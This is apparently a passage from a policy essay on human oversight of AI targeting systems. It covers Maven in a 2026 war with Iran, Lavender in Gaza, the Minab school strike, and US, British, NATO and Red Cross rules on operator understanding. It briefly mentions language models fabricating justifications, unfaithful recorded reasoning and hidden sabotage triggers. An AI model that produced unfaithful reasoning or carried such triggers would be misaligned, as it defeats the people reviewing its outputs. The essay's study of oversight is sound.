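Current systems add a harder problem, because they also help to choose what the operator looks at. Since 2017, Project Maven has grown from software for searching drone footage into the Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir. The United States used it throughout its 2026 war against Iran, Operation Epic Fury. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gives one of the fuller public accounts, drawing partly on a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. It runs roughly as follows:

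1. Maven gathers radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data.
2. It combines them into one picture of where enemy and friendly forces are.
3. Commanders request lists of targets by type, such as missile batteries or radar stations, and the software ranks them by importance.
4. For a given target, the software identifies the best-placed unit and suggests a direction of attack and a weapon.
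5. Officers are supposed to review every target before anyone orders a strike. A commander can then choose the strike package on the same screen.
6. After the strike, the software goes through damage reports and produces new lists within minutes.

The fifth step matters most here, but public sources give the least detail about it. They do not describe what the approving officer sees, how long the officer usually takes to decide, or how often the officer refuses.

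Sources also disagree about what the language model inside Maven does. Klare writes that Anthropic's Claude became part of the system in late 2024 and that the combination can generate and rank target lists. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* describes Claude as an additional reasoning layer. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets.

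These accounts could all be true if the model summarises and ranks candidates that came from elsewhere. An operator would need to know which of these the model is doing. They can compare a summary with its source records, at least for a few important targets, but a ranking is harder to check because they would have to look at the candidates the software put at the bottom. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can fabricate justifications, so a well-written paragraph beside each target might make checking harder.

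The military may also replace a model while people are using it. The Pentagon has barred Anthropic after a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and Klare reports that the Pentagon has recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over. Officers who had learned where one model tended to make mistakes would have to learn the next model's weaknesses.

The accuracy figures for Maven are old. Military Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, the software's accuracy fell below 30 percent. Today's software is probably much better, but it is still worth asking how much its accuracy drops in bad conditions.

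### A thousand targets in a day

American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to the Washington Institute, and more than 13,000 in 38 days. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to Congress, Stanley (2026) credited Maven and a companion data platform with helping to "compress targeting timelines from days into seconds". But a page later he says the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region was cut from weeks to hours. The seconds presumably refer to single steps, such as finding and combining data, and the hours to the whole process.

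Not every target came from AI. Stanley writes that the two systems "enabled" strikes on more than 13,000 targets, which is about the total for the whole campaign, so "enabled" must include much more than finding targets. Intelligence agencies record sites such as naval bases over many years and don't need AI to find them. The public figures don't show how many targets software proposed and how many it only helped to organise.

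The totals do allow some arithmetic about review:

24 × 60 × 60 seconds / 1,000 targets ≈ 86 seconds per target

That is the average interval between targets, and people often mistake it for the time available to check each one. Many people can check different targets at once. The work needed for 1,000 targets depends on how long each review takes:

| Review of each target | Total work | People needed, at eight hours each |
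|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | Under 6 person-hours | 1 |
| 10 minutes | About 167 person-hours | 21 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 person-hours | 125 |

Spending ten minutes reviewing each target struck on the first day would have taken 21 people one shift. If five specialists each had to spend ten minutes on every target, it would have taken about 105 people. That is still a small number compared with Maven's 50,000 users, although few of them would be qualified to judge a target. Over the 38 days, the average was about 340 targets a day, which would have taken eight people to review if one person spent ten minutes on each.

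The campaign moved too fast for one person to check every target carefully, but its speed did not by itself rule out careful checking by a group. A commander who wanted to approve all 1,000 targets personally would have had 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping, and would have relied almost entirely on a summary produced by other people and the software.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known report of very fast approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members of armed groups. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except a stamp of approval. The sources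 said the main check was that the target was a man.

The officers also said that the army had examined a sample and found Lavender right about 90 percent of the time. If that held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. An officer who listens to a recording to confirm that someone is male can catch only the women among them, not a male civilian whose phone records resemble a fighter's, which is the kind of mistake such software seems most likely to make. With 20 seconds and no other evidence, an officer could hardly have done better, and an explanation would have had to be faithful and very short to be useful.

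The Israeli military disputes this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify or predict who is a militant, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify each target. In December 2024, the Washington Post also described a fuller procedure than a 20-second glance. Its sources said that before the war, two pieces of intelligence from people had to confirm a prediction from Lavender, and that the army then reduced this to one. But a soldier told the paper that some poorly trained colleagues had attacked people without confirming the predictions at all.

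The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did during a particular period. Twenty seconds may also have been one person's part of a longer process. Neither account establishes how the whole army behaved, since one comes from six anonymous officers and the other describes written rules that people may not have followed. The survey experiment with Israeli personnel doesn't settle the matter because it didn't reproduce the conditions the officers described.

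If the 20-second figure is right, the number of targets did not make such short reviews necessary. Spending ten minutes reviewing each of 37,000 people would take about 6,200 person-hours, or 26 people working eight-hour days for a month.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger.

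The school stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base, and its building had once belonged to the base. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that the building was fenced off and turned into a school more than a decade before the strike. In The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026), people briefed on the preliminary findings said that the Defense Intelligence Agency had given Central Command data that labelled the building a military target. Officers there used this outdated data to create the coordinates. According to The Washington Post (2026), the building was on the target list as a suspected arms depot.

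A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the information never reached the people developing targets. The Pentagon had also cut the office that was updating its no-strike lists, which record protected places such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who had worked in that office, said that people in the Pentagon knew the lists were out of date.

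The Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence, according to a CNN report recounted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). CNN's Zachary Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, writes that senior commanders bypassed such warnings and approved the strikes. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

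It is still unclear whether AI played any part in the school strike. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) also cites sources who blame people. Klare calls AI's role unclear, but describes a preliminary assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision. Both accounts could be right, because a person could have mislabelled the building years before software ranked it and forwarded it as a target.

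The official findings might resolve this, but the Pentagon had not released them when Cohen reported in July. Central Command had received the investigation in April. Cohen's sources said that commanders had also not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. President Trump has said he does not think the United States was responsible.

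Based on what is known, an explanation would probably not have saved the school. A system that accurately explained why the building was on the list would have cited the agency's record, which was wrong. The useful clue was the record's age, and warnings about that already existed. People had the transparency that researchers recommend and went ahead anyway.

A recent photograph would have been a better check, particularly because murals covered the schoolyard walls. By the figures in the table above, spending an hour on fresh imagery for every first-day target would have taken 125 people one shift, and some of that work could have been done before the war began. There may have been fewer suitable analysts and images than this would require, but only the targets with old intelligence needed the extra hour. A rule that held back those targets until someone had looked again would have made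 the warning harder to bypass, though a commander with the authority to waive the rule might still have done so.

### Is approval becoming a formality?

Critics of fast targeting think the person at the end of the process is becoming a rubber stamp. Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, fears approval "could end up just being a mere formality". Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September made a similar point. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a human in the loop creates a false sense of security.

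Kahn does not oppose automation, however. She notes that the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer does better alone and a correction makes a crash more likely. She argues that a person's presence doesn't show whether the person improves the result. The Navy can find out for catapult launches because it has done many thousands of them and knows what success looks like, but a targeting staff may not learn for months that a building was a school.

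Defenders answer that most of the checking happens before the final click and is done by a much larger staff. Analysts identify the site, others choose the weapon and estimate the harm to civilians, and advisers consider the result. In British practice, according to *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026), a legal adviser addresses whether the force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser addresses whether it should. After that work, ten seconds might be enough for a commander's approval. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether AI supports these decisions or controls them.

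A staff of ordinary size could properly review a thousand targets, which supports the defenders' case more than critics tend to admit. Minab is a problem for their argument because the earlier work there was wrong, and every later reviewer who relied on it repeated the mistake. When five people consult the same record, their reviews amount to one check. Early reviews also go out of date, so a target needs another review if there is a long gap before the strike.

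Outsiders can't easily tell how often the earlier review is sound. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* quotes Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, as confident that a human is in the loop during strikes, but the headline gives a reason to question the basis for such confidence. The record of strikes doesn't show how sound the review is either. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined the early use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm rose when the technology arrived, but a campaign's pace and rules can change at the same time as its software, so the rise alone doesn't show what effect the software had.

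Slower targeting without AI has not been reliably safe. Lawfare describes the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's review found that operators had followed the driver for about eight hours and interpreted his ordinary errands as preparations for an attack. Like the crew of the Vincennes, they fitted the evidence to what they already believed. They had far more than 86 seconds, but they seem to have lacked someone whose job was to argue that the driver might be innocent.

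Summers thinks that armed forces can't maintain their present form of oversight at machine speed and should use the same technology to redesign it. The Minab case suggests what that might involve. Software that can rank thousands of targets can also find the ones whose latest image is years old, compare them with public maps, and send the doubtful ones to an analyst. The software would miss some, and someone would have to test how many, but the analyst could spend their ten minutes on the buildings that most need checking.

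This works best for fixed targets. A missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel may be gone in 15 minutes, and no earlier staff will have reviewed it. The defenders' reply is weak for such a target, because nearly all the checking has to happen between the first sighting and the shot. In that time an operator might be able to check when the latest image was taken, whether a second sensor agrees, and whether anyone else is near the vehicle. The operator has to know already whether the software tends to mistake water tankers for launchers.

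## What must an operator understand under law and military policy?

An operator with only minutes to decide must already know where the software tends to go wrong. American weapons policy relies on the same idea, so it focuses mainly on testing weapons and training their operators, and requires very little explanation of individual decisions.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). They bind everyone in the Pentagon and the armed services who designs, buys, tests or uses autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

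With either kind, commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations, which described the phrase as deliberately vague because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. The phrase does not require a person to approve every shot. For example, a captain who decides when to switch on a ship's missile defences, and for how long, may already have exercised enough judgment. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, notes that "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 version doesn't use the term either.

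The directive refers to explanation only once, when it requires designers to choose technology and data that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". This means that a person must be able to explain the technology, and that person could be an engineer far from the battlefield. The directive does not require the weapon to explain itself, or anyone to explain why it selected a particular target. The requirement becomes stricter as the potential harm from a mistaken attack increases.

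Operators get more practical guarantees. The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing what they have to do and what the system will do. It must also give feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. These requirements are mostly Level 1 in Chen's transparency model, with a little prediction added. Such an interface would have helped the officer at the Patriot battery who did not realise that readying the launchers would make them fire.

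The services must also certify that operators have been trained, and the training must ensure that operators and commanders understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy" in realistic conditions. Testers must try the weapon against an adaptive enemy, look for unexpected behaviour, and retest after software changes. Someone must also monitor whether changes in the operating environment call for more tests. If a missile's software learned to recognise vehicles in a desert, moving it to a forest should prompt new tests before an operator has to decide whether to trust its labels.

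Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The main exemptions are for supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the rule about human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the Pentagon to limit these waivers, and notes that the directive doesn't bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

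A bigger gap concerns decision-support systems. The directive covers software that cues or prioritises targets as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, but it excludes systems that are not weapons, so it probably does not cover a separate program that ranks targets for a whole headquarters, as Maven does. The person firing a missile may therefore have a formal right to an understandable interface that the analyst who put the target on the list does not. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would be sensible, because the software may have shaped the most important decision before anyone fires.

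### The 2026 rewrite

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted principles that cover all its AI, including decision-support systems, and it later wrote them into the directive. AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that relevant personnel have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", with data sources and documentation that others can audit. A program manager could meet this requirement with good records and a training course.

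These rules may change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. By early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have published a replacement, so the 2023 wording is still the best public guide.

The memorandum requires national security AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but does not list explainability. The nearest item is controllability, defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. Someone can do this without knowing why the system acted as it did. The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing AI and a training curriculum that covers its limitations.

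The ethical principles seem to have survived, but their status is insecure. The memorandum does not mention them, but it rescinds the Biden administration's memorandum on AI and national security along with "associated guidance", and it requires agencies to bring their other policies into line. In January, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had already told the department to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) says that order implied a reassessment of the department's earlier restraints.

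Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* reports that two former officials were fairly relaxed about the memorandum. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, saw more continuity than change. Jack Shanahan, who founded Project Maven, approved of the emphasis on testing but called speed without proper testing "a catastrophe waiting to happen". There is some reason to worry about that, since Liang reports that this year's budget request would cut the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds. Relying on testing instead of explanation is reasonable only if the testing is done.

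Congress may put some of the rules into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would legally require "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require human supervision, a way to intervene, adequate monitoring data for the people in control, and records of "target selection data and logic". The record-keeping rule is the closest thing in American proposals to a duty to preserve a machine's reasons, though the records would be more useful to an investigator afterwards than to an operator at the time. They might also be unfaithful, since a language model's written reasoning may leave out what decided the answer. The House committee's version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to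 include such protections.

The vagueness of "appropriate" also has critics. An expert named Tsotniashvili told Small Wars Journal that ambiguity serves those who deploy the systems. That is partly right, because a program is unlikely to fail an unwritten standard. But it would be hard to write one fixed rule that suits both a missile-defence gun that must fire within seconds and a planning staff that has a week.

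### A contract as a limit on autonomy

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about who decides how much human oversight a weapon needs. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to change the contract to remove this restriction, and Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, an objection about performance rather than explanation.

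The Pentagon held that a supplier should not restrict lawful military uses. Since Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass review, "any lawful use" could include them. The June memorandum supported this position by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that forces depend on. This leaves decisions about oversight to the Pentagon and Congress, and makes the wording of the rewritten directive more important.

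### British, NATO and international commitments

The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, says the policies of Australia's partners are formulated differently but based on the same law. Their wording on understanding is also very similar.

The UK's rules are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Its first part is mandatory within British defence and applies to AI in general, so it covers decision-support systems, where American policy has a gap. NATO's members agreed their principles of responsible use in 2021. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is an American initiative from 2023 that more than fifty states have endorsed, though not China or Russia.

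| Text | Wording | Whose understanding | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | "explainable by relevant personnel" | Not specified further | Binding within the Pentagon |
| Pentagon AI principles | "appropriate understanding of the technology" | Relevant personnel | Binding for weapons, through the directive |
| JSP 936 | "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | Depends on the role | Binding within British defence |
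| NATO principles | "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Not specified | Political commitment |
| Political Declaration | "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems" | People who use the AI or approve its use | Political commitment |

The 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the source of the British principle, gives the fullest account of what "appropriately" might mean. Depending on the job, someone may need to know what a system is for, where not to use it, how well it performs and how it fails. The ministry accepts that some machine-learning systems are difficult to explain fully, but it requires that people be able to audit either these systems or their outputs well enough to satisfy whoever is formally accountable. Checking outputs is much easier than explaining them. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the ministry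 also requires "context-appropriate human involvement".

NATO is the only one of these bodies to name a principle "Explainability and Traceability", but the text under that heading describes reviews, sources, procedures and validation, and does not commit NATO to showing operators reasons on a screen.

The Political Declaration is the most specific about operators. It calls on states to train people who use or approve military AI so that they can make judgements suited to the context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Automation bias is the right risk to address, but the experiments with cadets did not show that education in AI prevents it. A state could provide and document the training without knowing whether it had made anyone better at rejecting wrong advice.

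### What an attacker must do

The law of armed conflict binds armed forces regardless of their own policies. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the main duties of an attacker. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but they accept many of its rules as binding customary law.

Suppose software nominates a warehouse as a weapons depot. The rule of distinction allows a commander to attack only military objectives and people who are lawful targets, so the warehouse must really be serving a military purpose. The rule of proportionality forbids the attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The commander must also take feasible precautions, which include doing "everything feasible to verify" the target, choosing weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target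 turns out to be civilian.

"Feasible" generally means what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. If there is doubt about whether a house, school or other building normally used by civilians is serving a military purpose, Additional Protocol I requires the presumption that it is not. The Pentagon's legal manual has required a similar presumption since 2023.

None of these rules mentions software or directly requires a commander to know why a program produced an output. But a commander does need a reason to believe that the warehouse is a depot, which people easily confuse with why the program listed it. Photographs of soldiers unloading rockets there would support the attack even if the program listed the warehouse because of the colour of its roof.

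The reasons for the program's output become important when that output is most of the evidence. If the commander has only a score of 0.9, the case for attacking depends on what the score measures, which data went into it, and how often the program is right about warehouses like this one. If the officers' account of Lavender is accurate, those who checked only that a target was male relied on the program for most of their evidence.

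### Is a reliability figure enough?

The law sets no percentage at which a target becomes certain enough to attack. If a list of 100 nominated targets is 90 percent accurate, a commander knows that about ten are wrong but not which ten. Suppose a ten-minute look at recent images would expose half of those errors. A planning staff with a day to spare could hardly claim to have done everything feasible if it skipped that check, however accurate the program is on average. A crew with one minute before a missile lands may have no better option than to trust a well-tested system. So the same knowledge of the software could be adequate for the crew but inadequate for the staff.

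A commander judging proportionality needs to know more than whether a program identifies targets reliably. The program could identify every depot correctly and still have no data on the families living next door. If another program estimates the civilian harm, the commander needs to know whether the estimate includes people who have fled to the area since the last census.

Courts generally judge commanders by what a reasonable person would have done with the information available at the time. Displaying more information can therefore increase a commander's responsibility, because ignoring a warning is harder to defend than never having had one. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike, and those warnings could matter for this reason.

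### The dispute over performance and explanation

The Dutch-based researchers Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers make one of the more careful legal arguments for explainability. In *Algorithmic Fog of War* (2021), they accept that the law does not regulate opaque AI directly, but argue that attackers who cannot foresee or explain what a system will do may be unable to meet their other duties, so using a fully opaque system could be unlawful. In *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), they treat performance and explainability as legal requirements that can conflict, and try to derive formal rules for choosing between them.

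Their argument about foresight is strong. A commander has to judge beforehand what an attack will do, and a test score supports that judgement only if the test resembled the battle. An explanation can also help after a mistake. If a program labels a school bus as a troop carrier, the commander has to decide whether to stop using the program. It would help to know whether the cause was a dirty lens or a fault that affects every bus.

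People who give priority to performance reply that armed forces already rely on many things they can't explain in detail, including dogs, human informants and missile seekers. The duty to reduce civilian harm could even require the more accurate system. Suppose an opaque program wrongly nominates 2 civilian objects per 100 targets and an explainable one wrongly nominates 5. The number of errors left after human review is

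remaining errors = errors × (1 − share that reviewers catch)

In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with logic questions, people corrected 27.5 percent of the AI's errors when they saw only its answer and 47.5 percent when they also read its explanation. At those rates, the opaque program would leave about 1.5 errors uncorrected and the explainable one about 2.6. The explainable program would be safer only if it made fewer than about 2.8 errors before correction. The rates come from a very different task and from one of the experiments most favourable to explanation, so this calculation is only illustrative. It suggests that explanation can justify a small loss of accuracy but probably not a large one.

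The performance argument also has a weakness, because whether one option is more accurate than another depends on the conditions. Shaya's radar classifier did badly on new terrain but might have been the more accurate option in a test on the old terrain. A commander who relies on performance therefore needs evidence from conditions like the present ones and a way to notice when they change.

The law seems to require enough understanding to judge the particular attack, whatever the source of that understanding. It may come from an explanation, independent evidence, a relevant test record or a second sensor. Kwik and van Engers's argument is most persuasive where an attacker has none of these. It is harder to argue that an analyst who has verified a target independently breaks the law by not knowing how the software found it.

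### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants stricter rules than existing law. In 2021, it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit the targets, duration, area and scale of the rest. The first ban concerns a weapon's effects, which a user might be able to explain without being able to explain its internal calculations. For example, the user might be able to explain that the weapon will attack any radar transmitting within ten kilometres during the next hour. For decision-support systems, the ICRC's general view is that AI should help people make legal judgements and not replace them.

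Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2013 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. The 2025 version of their draft, known as the rolling text, uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This combines "judgment", the term the United States prefers, with "control", which many other states and campaigners favour. The draft also includes training for users and measures to reduce automation bias.

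In November 2026, governments decided to start developing international rules. The United States and Russia have both opposed a binding treaty.

Even a binding treaty might not help the analyst in a targeting cell. The 2025 draft covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention in those tasks. If software draws up a list of targets and an officer approves each entry, a person has intervened, even if each approval takes 20 seconds.

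## How much explanation does each person need?

An attacker has to understand enough to judge the particular attack, but the law of armed conflict does not specify where that understanding must come from. Specialists disagree about the best source. Some think operators need the machine's reasons. Others would rely on long familiarity with the machine, on testing, or on checks by other machines when nobody can follow the reasons.

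### Reasons as the basis of trust

Nicholas Carroll, writing in The Forge, an Australian defence website, argues that commanders need to know the reasons behind a system's output. In his example, a soldier's targeting system reports with high confidence that enemy fighters are in a building. The system may have detected a pattern of foot traffic or heat that it learned to associate with fighters, but the soldier doesn't know that. The commander must either act on a judgement nobody can explain or hold back and perhaps miss a real threat. Carroll argues that commanders also have to justify their decisions to superiors, politicians and the public, which is hard if they can't say what the system's output was based on. Motley, writing for Brookings, adds that people who don't know why a machine failed may be unable to stop it failing the same way again.

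Carroll suggests that a system could list the features behind its judgement, such as movement patterns, radio emissions and recent locations. How much this helps depends on what the soldier can check. If the system cites foot traffic, the soldier may know of a bakery on the ground floor that could explain it. If it cites a heat pattern like those in its training data, the soldier has nothing to compare it with and will probably just feel surer. In the civilian experiments, explanations likewise helped with logic questions, which readers could check, but not with visual puzzles.

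Someone who knows that a system was right in 980 of 1,000 similar cases has good grounds for trusting it without an explanation of its current output, so that trust isn't blind. A commander also has to justify a decision with evidence about the building, not with an explanation of why the software flagged it.

Motley's point about repeated failures is stronger, but it applies mainly to the engineers who can repair the fault. An operator who knows that the system fails in fog can avoid a repeat without knowing why it fails.

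### The handler and the dog

The philosopher Nathan Wood argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) that explanations mainly serve the engineers who design AI systems and troubleshoot their faults, rather than soldiers. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. A missile that homes in on radar signals, for example, follows clear rules, and its user only has to know when it will and won't work.

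When a learned system operates without supervision, an explanation is useless during the mission because nobody is there to read it. An explanation read beforehand doesn't help much either, since it would have to cover every angle, temperature and lighting condition in which the system might encounter a target.

Where a person does supervise, Wood argues that an explanation short enough to read in combat will leave out many of the subtle factors behind a decision, while a complete one would take too long and might require an engineer's training. Short explanations can also mislead. In an example Wood takes from Rudin, two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog look almost alike, although one shows the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute.

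More unusually, Wood claims that good explanations could make teams worse. An armed force might decide that anyone trained on a similar system can operate this one by reading its explanations, an attitude Wood calls "one training fits all". Officials might also treat explainability as a "check box" that makes a system fit to deploy, and put less effort into preparing the people who will use it. Wood gives no data for either danger, but the second is easy to imagine because adding a panel of explanations to a screen is cheaper than training a thousand operators for a month.

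Wood would rather have operators resemble dog handlers. Wood's own Labrador, Buddy, has six recognisable ways of sniffing, including one for aimless curiosity and another for food he knows is nearby. A stranger couldn't tell them apart. Written instructions would hardly help, because a stranger who read that Buddy sniffs faster near food wouldn't know how fast he normally sniffs. An animal psychologist may understand dogs in general far better than the handler does and still be worse at predicting what Buddy will do.

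Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, builds this into a theory of trust. Wood draws on the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people may trust someone for being reliable and capable, or for being sincere and ethical. An opaque machine can earn the first kind of trust by performing well in many different tests. People also trust each other without seeing into each other's minds. Wood therefore wants handlers to get involved while developers are still training the system, try to break it, and stay involved when engineers repair it.

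### How far the analogy holds

The comparison with human minds is limited because people, though opaque to each other, are also alike. A sergeant can predict how a tired soldier will behave partly from having been tired, and can ask the soldier a question and judge the answer. The sergeant has no similar experience to draw on with an image classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon.

Familiarity also depends on feedback. A dog's handler finds out within seconds whether there was food under the bush. A pilot gets fairly quick feedback from an uncrewed wingman's flying, but an analyst may wait months to learn that a building was a school. An analyst who approved targets for ten years without learning the results would become very confident, but would not necessarily become good at the job.

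People can learn the wrong lessons from experience even when feedback is quick. In the StarCraft experiment by Druce and colleagues, players watched their AI helper fail repeatedly and still formed badly mistaken ideas about why, until explanations corrected them. They had only a short time with the helper, so the result doesn't refute an argument for months of handling. Wood also concedes in a footnote that owners don't always predict their dogs' behaviour well and that some technical knowledge is necessary. In another, Wood accepts that explanations might help a handler who already knows the system, or might dull the handler's instincts, and that only experiments can settle the question.

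The biggest difference is how quickly the partner can change. A dog changes as it ages and learns, but its handler sees it happen. On 24 February 2026, a YFQ-44A switched from one company's mission software to another's without landing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) reports that the aircraft completed combat-like test points with both programs. For a pilot flying alongside, this would be like a handler's dog suddenly having another dog's mind.

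In a 2026 paper, Wood suggests pairing each handler with a program that can move from one aircraft to another, so that handlers don't become too attached to equipment they may have to sacrifice. Attachment is a serious worry, since Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. The Air Force test did roughly the reverse of what Wood proposes, keeping the aircraft and replacing the program, which is the part a handler would have got to know. But the test was a demonstration and doesn't show that the service would swap programs during combat.

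Targeting staffs may face even faster changes. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for vendors' latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) quotes the strategy memorandum, which makes this "a primary procurement criterion". An analyst who needed three months to learn how a model behaves might never catch up if models were replaced every month.

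An armed force could reduce the problem by keeping a set of familiar cases, including known failures, and running each new version of the system on them. Operators would then get a short list of the answers that had changed. The list wouldn't explain the changes, but experienced operators would learn from it which habits to unlearn.

Wood lists other ways machines differ from dogs. An enemy can jam a machine or corrupt its training data, and one fault can spread across a whole fleet of networked machines. Familiarity with a system is especially unhelpful against a saboteur's hidden trigger, because the system behaves perfectly until the enemy activates the trigger. One advantage of copying is that if a hundred aircraft run the same version, a hundred pilots can pool what they learn about it, which dog handlers can't do because each works with a different animal.

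Relying on familiarity therefore works well for a system that stays the same and whose user soon learns whether it was right, but poorly for a targeting model that changes every month and whose mistakes are discovered after a year.

### Testing in place of reasons

Wood's handlers learn mostly by experience, but someone else can gather that experience for them. In *Trust but Verify*, Perry (2026), a US Air Force officer, treats language models as junior lieutenants who have to earn trust through performance. Perry points out that officers often explain their decisions with rationalisations constructed afterwards, and that nobody expects them to describe what their neurons were doing. Stopping to question a model's logic during a fight could be fatal, so commanders should rely on the vetting done beforehand.

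Perry favors keeping records of a model's reasoning for later review. After Operation Eagle Claw, the failed American attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980, reviewers needed a credible record of decisions to learn what had gone wrong in planning and coordination. Perry also wants commanders to be given reasons when there is time to think. A commander considering a plan should know whether it rests on an intelligence report, a prediction about the enemy or a shortage of supplies.

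The argument for testing is most convincing when an operator has only seconds. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, which makes energy weapons for use against drones, says crews facing a mass of drones must already trust their system (Barrett, 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*). Hiatt's company would benefit from that trust, but he is right about the time pressure, because nobody can read a paragraph about each drone in a swarm.

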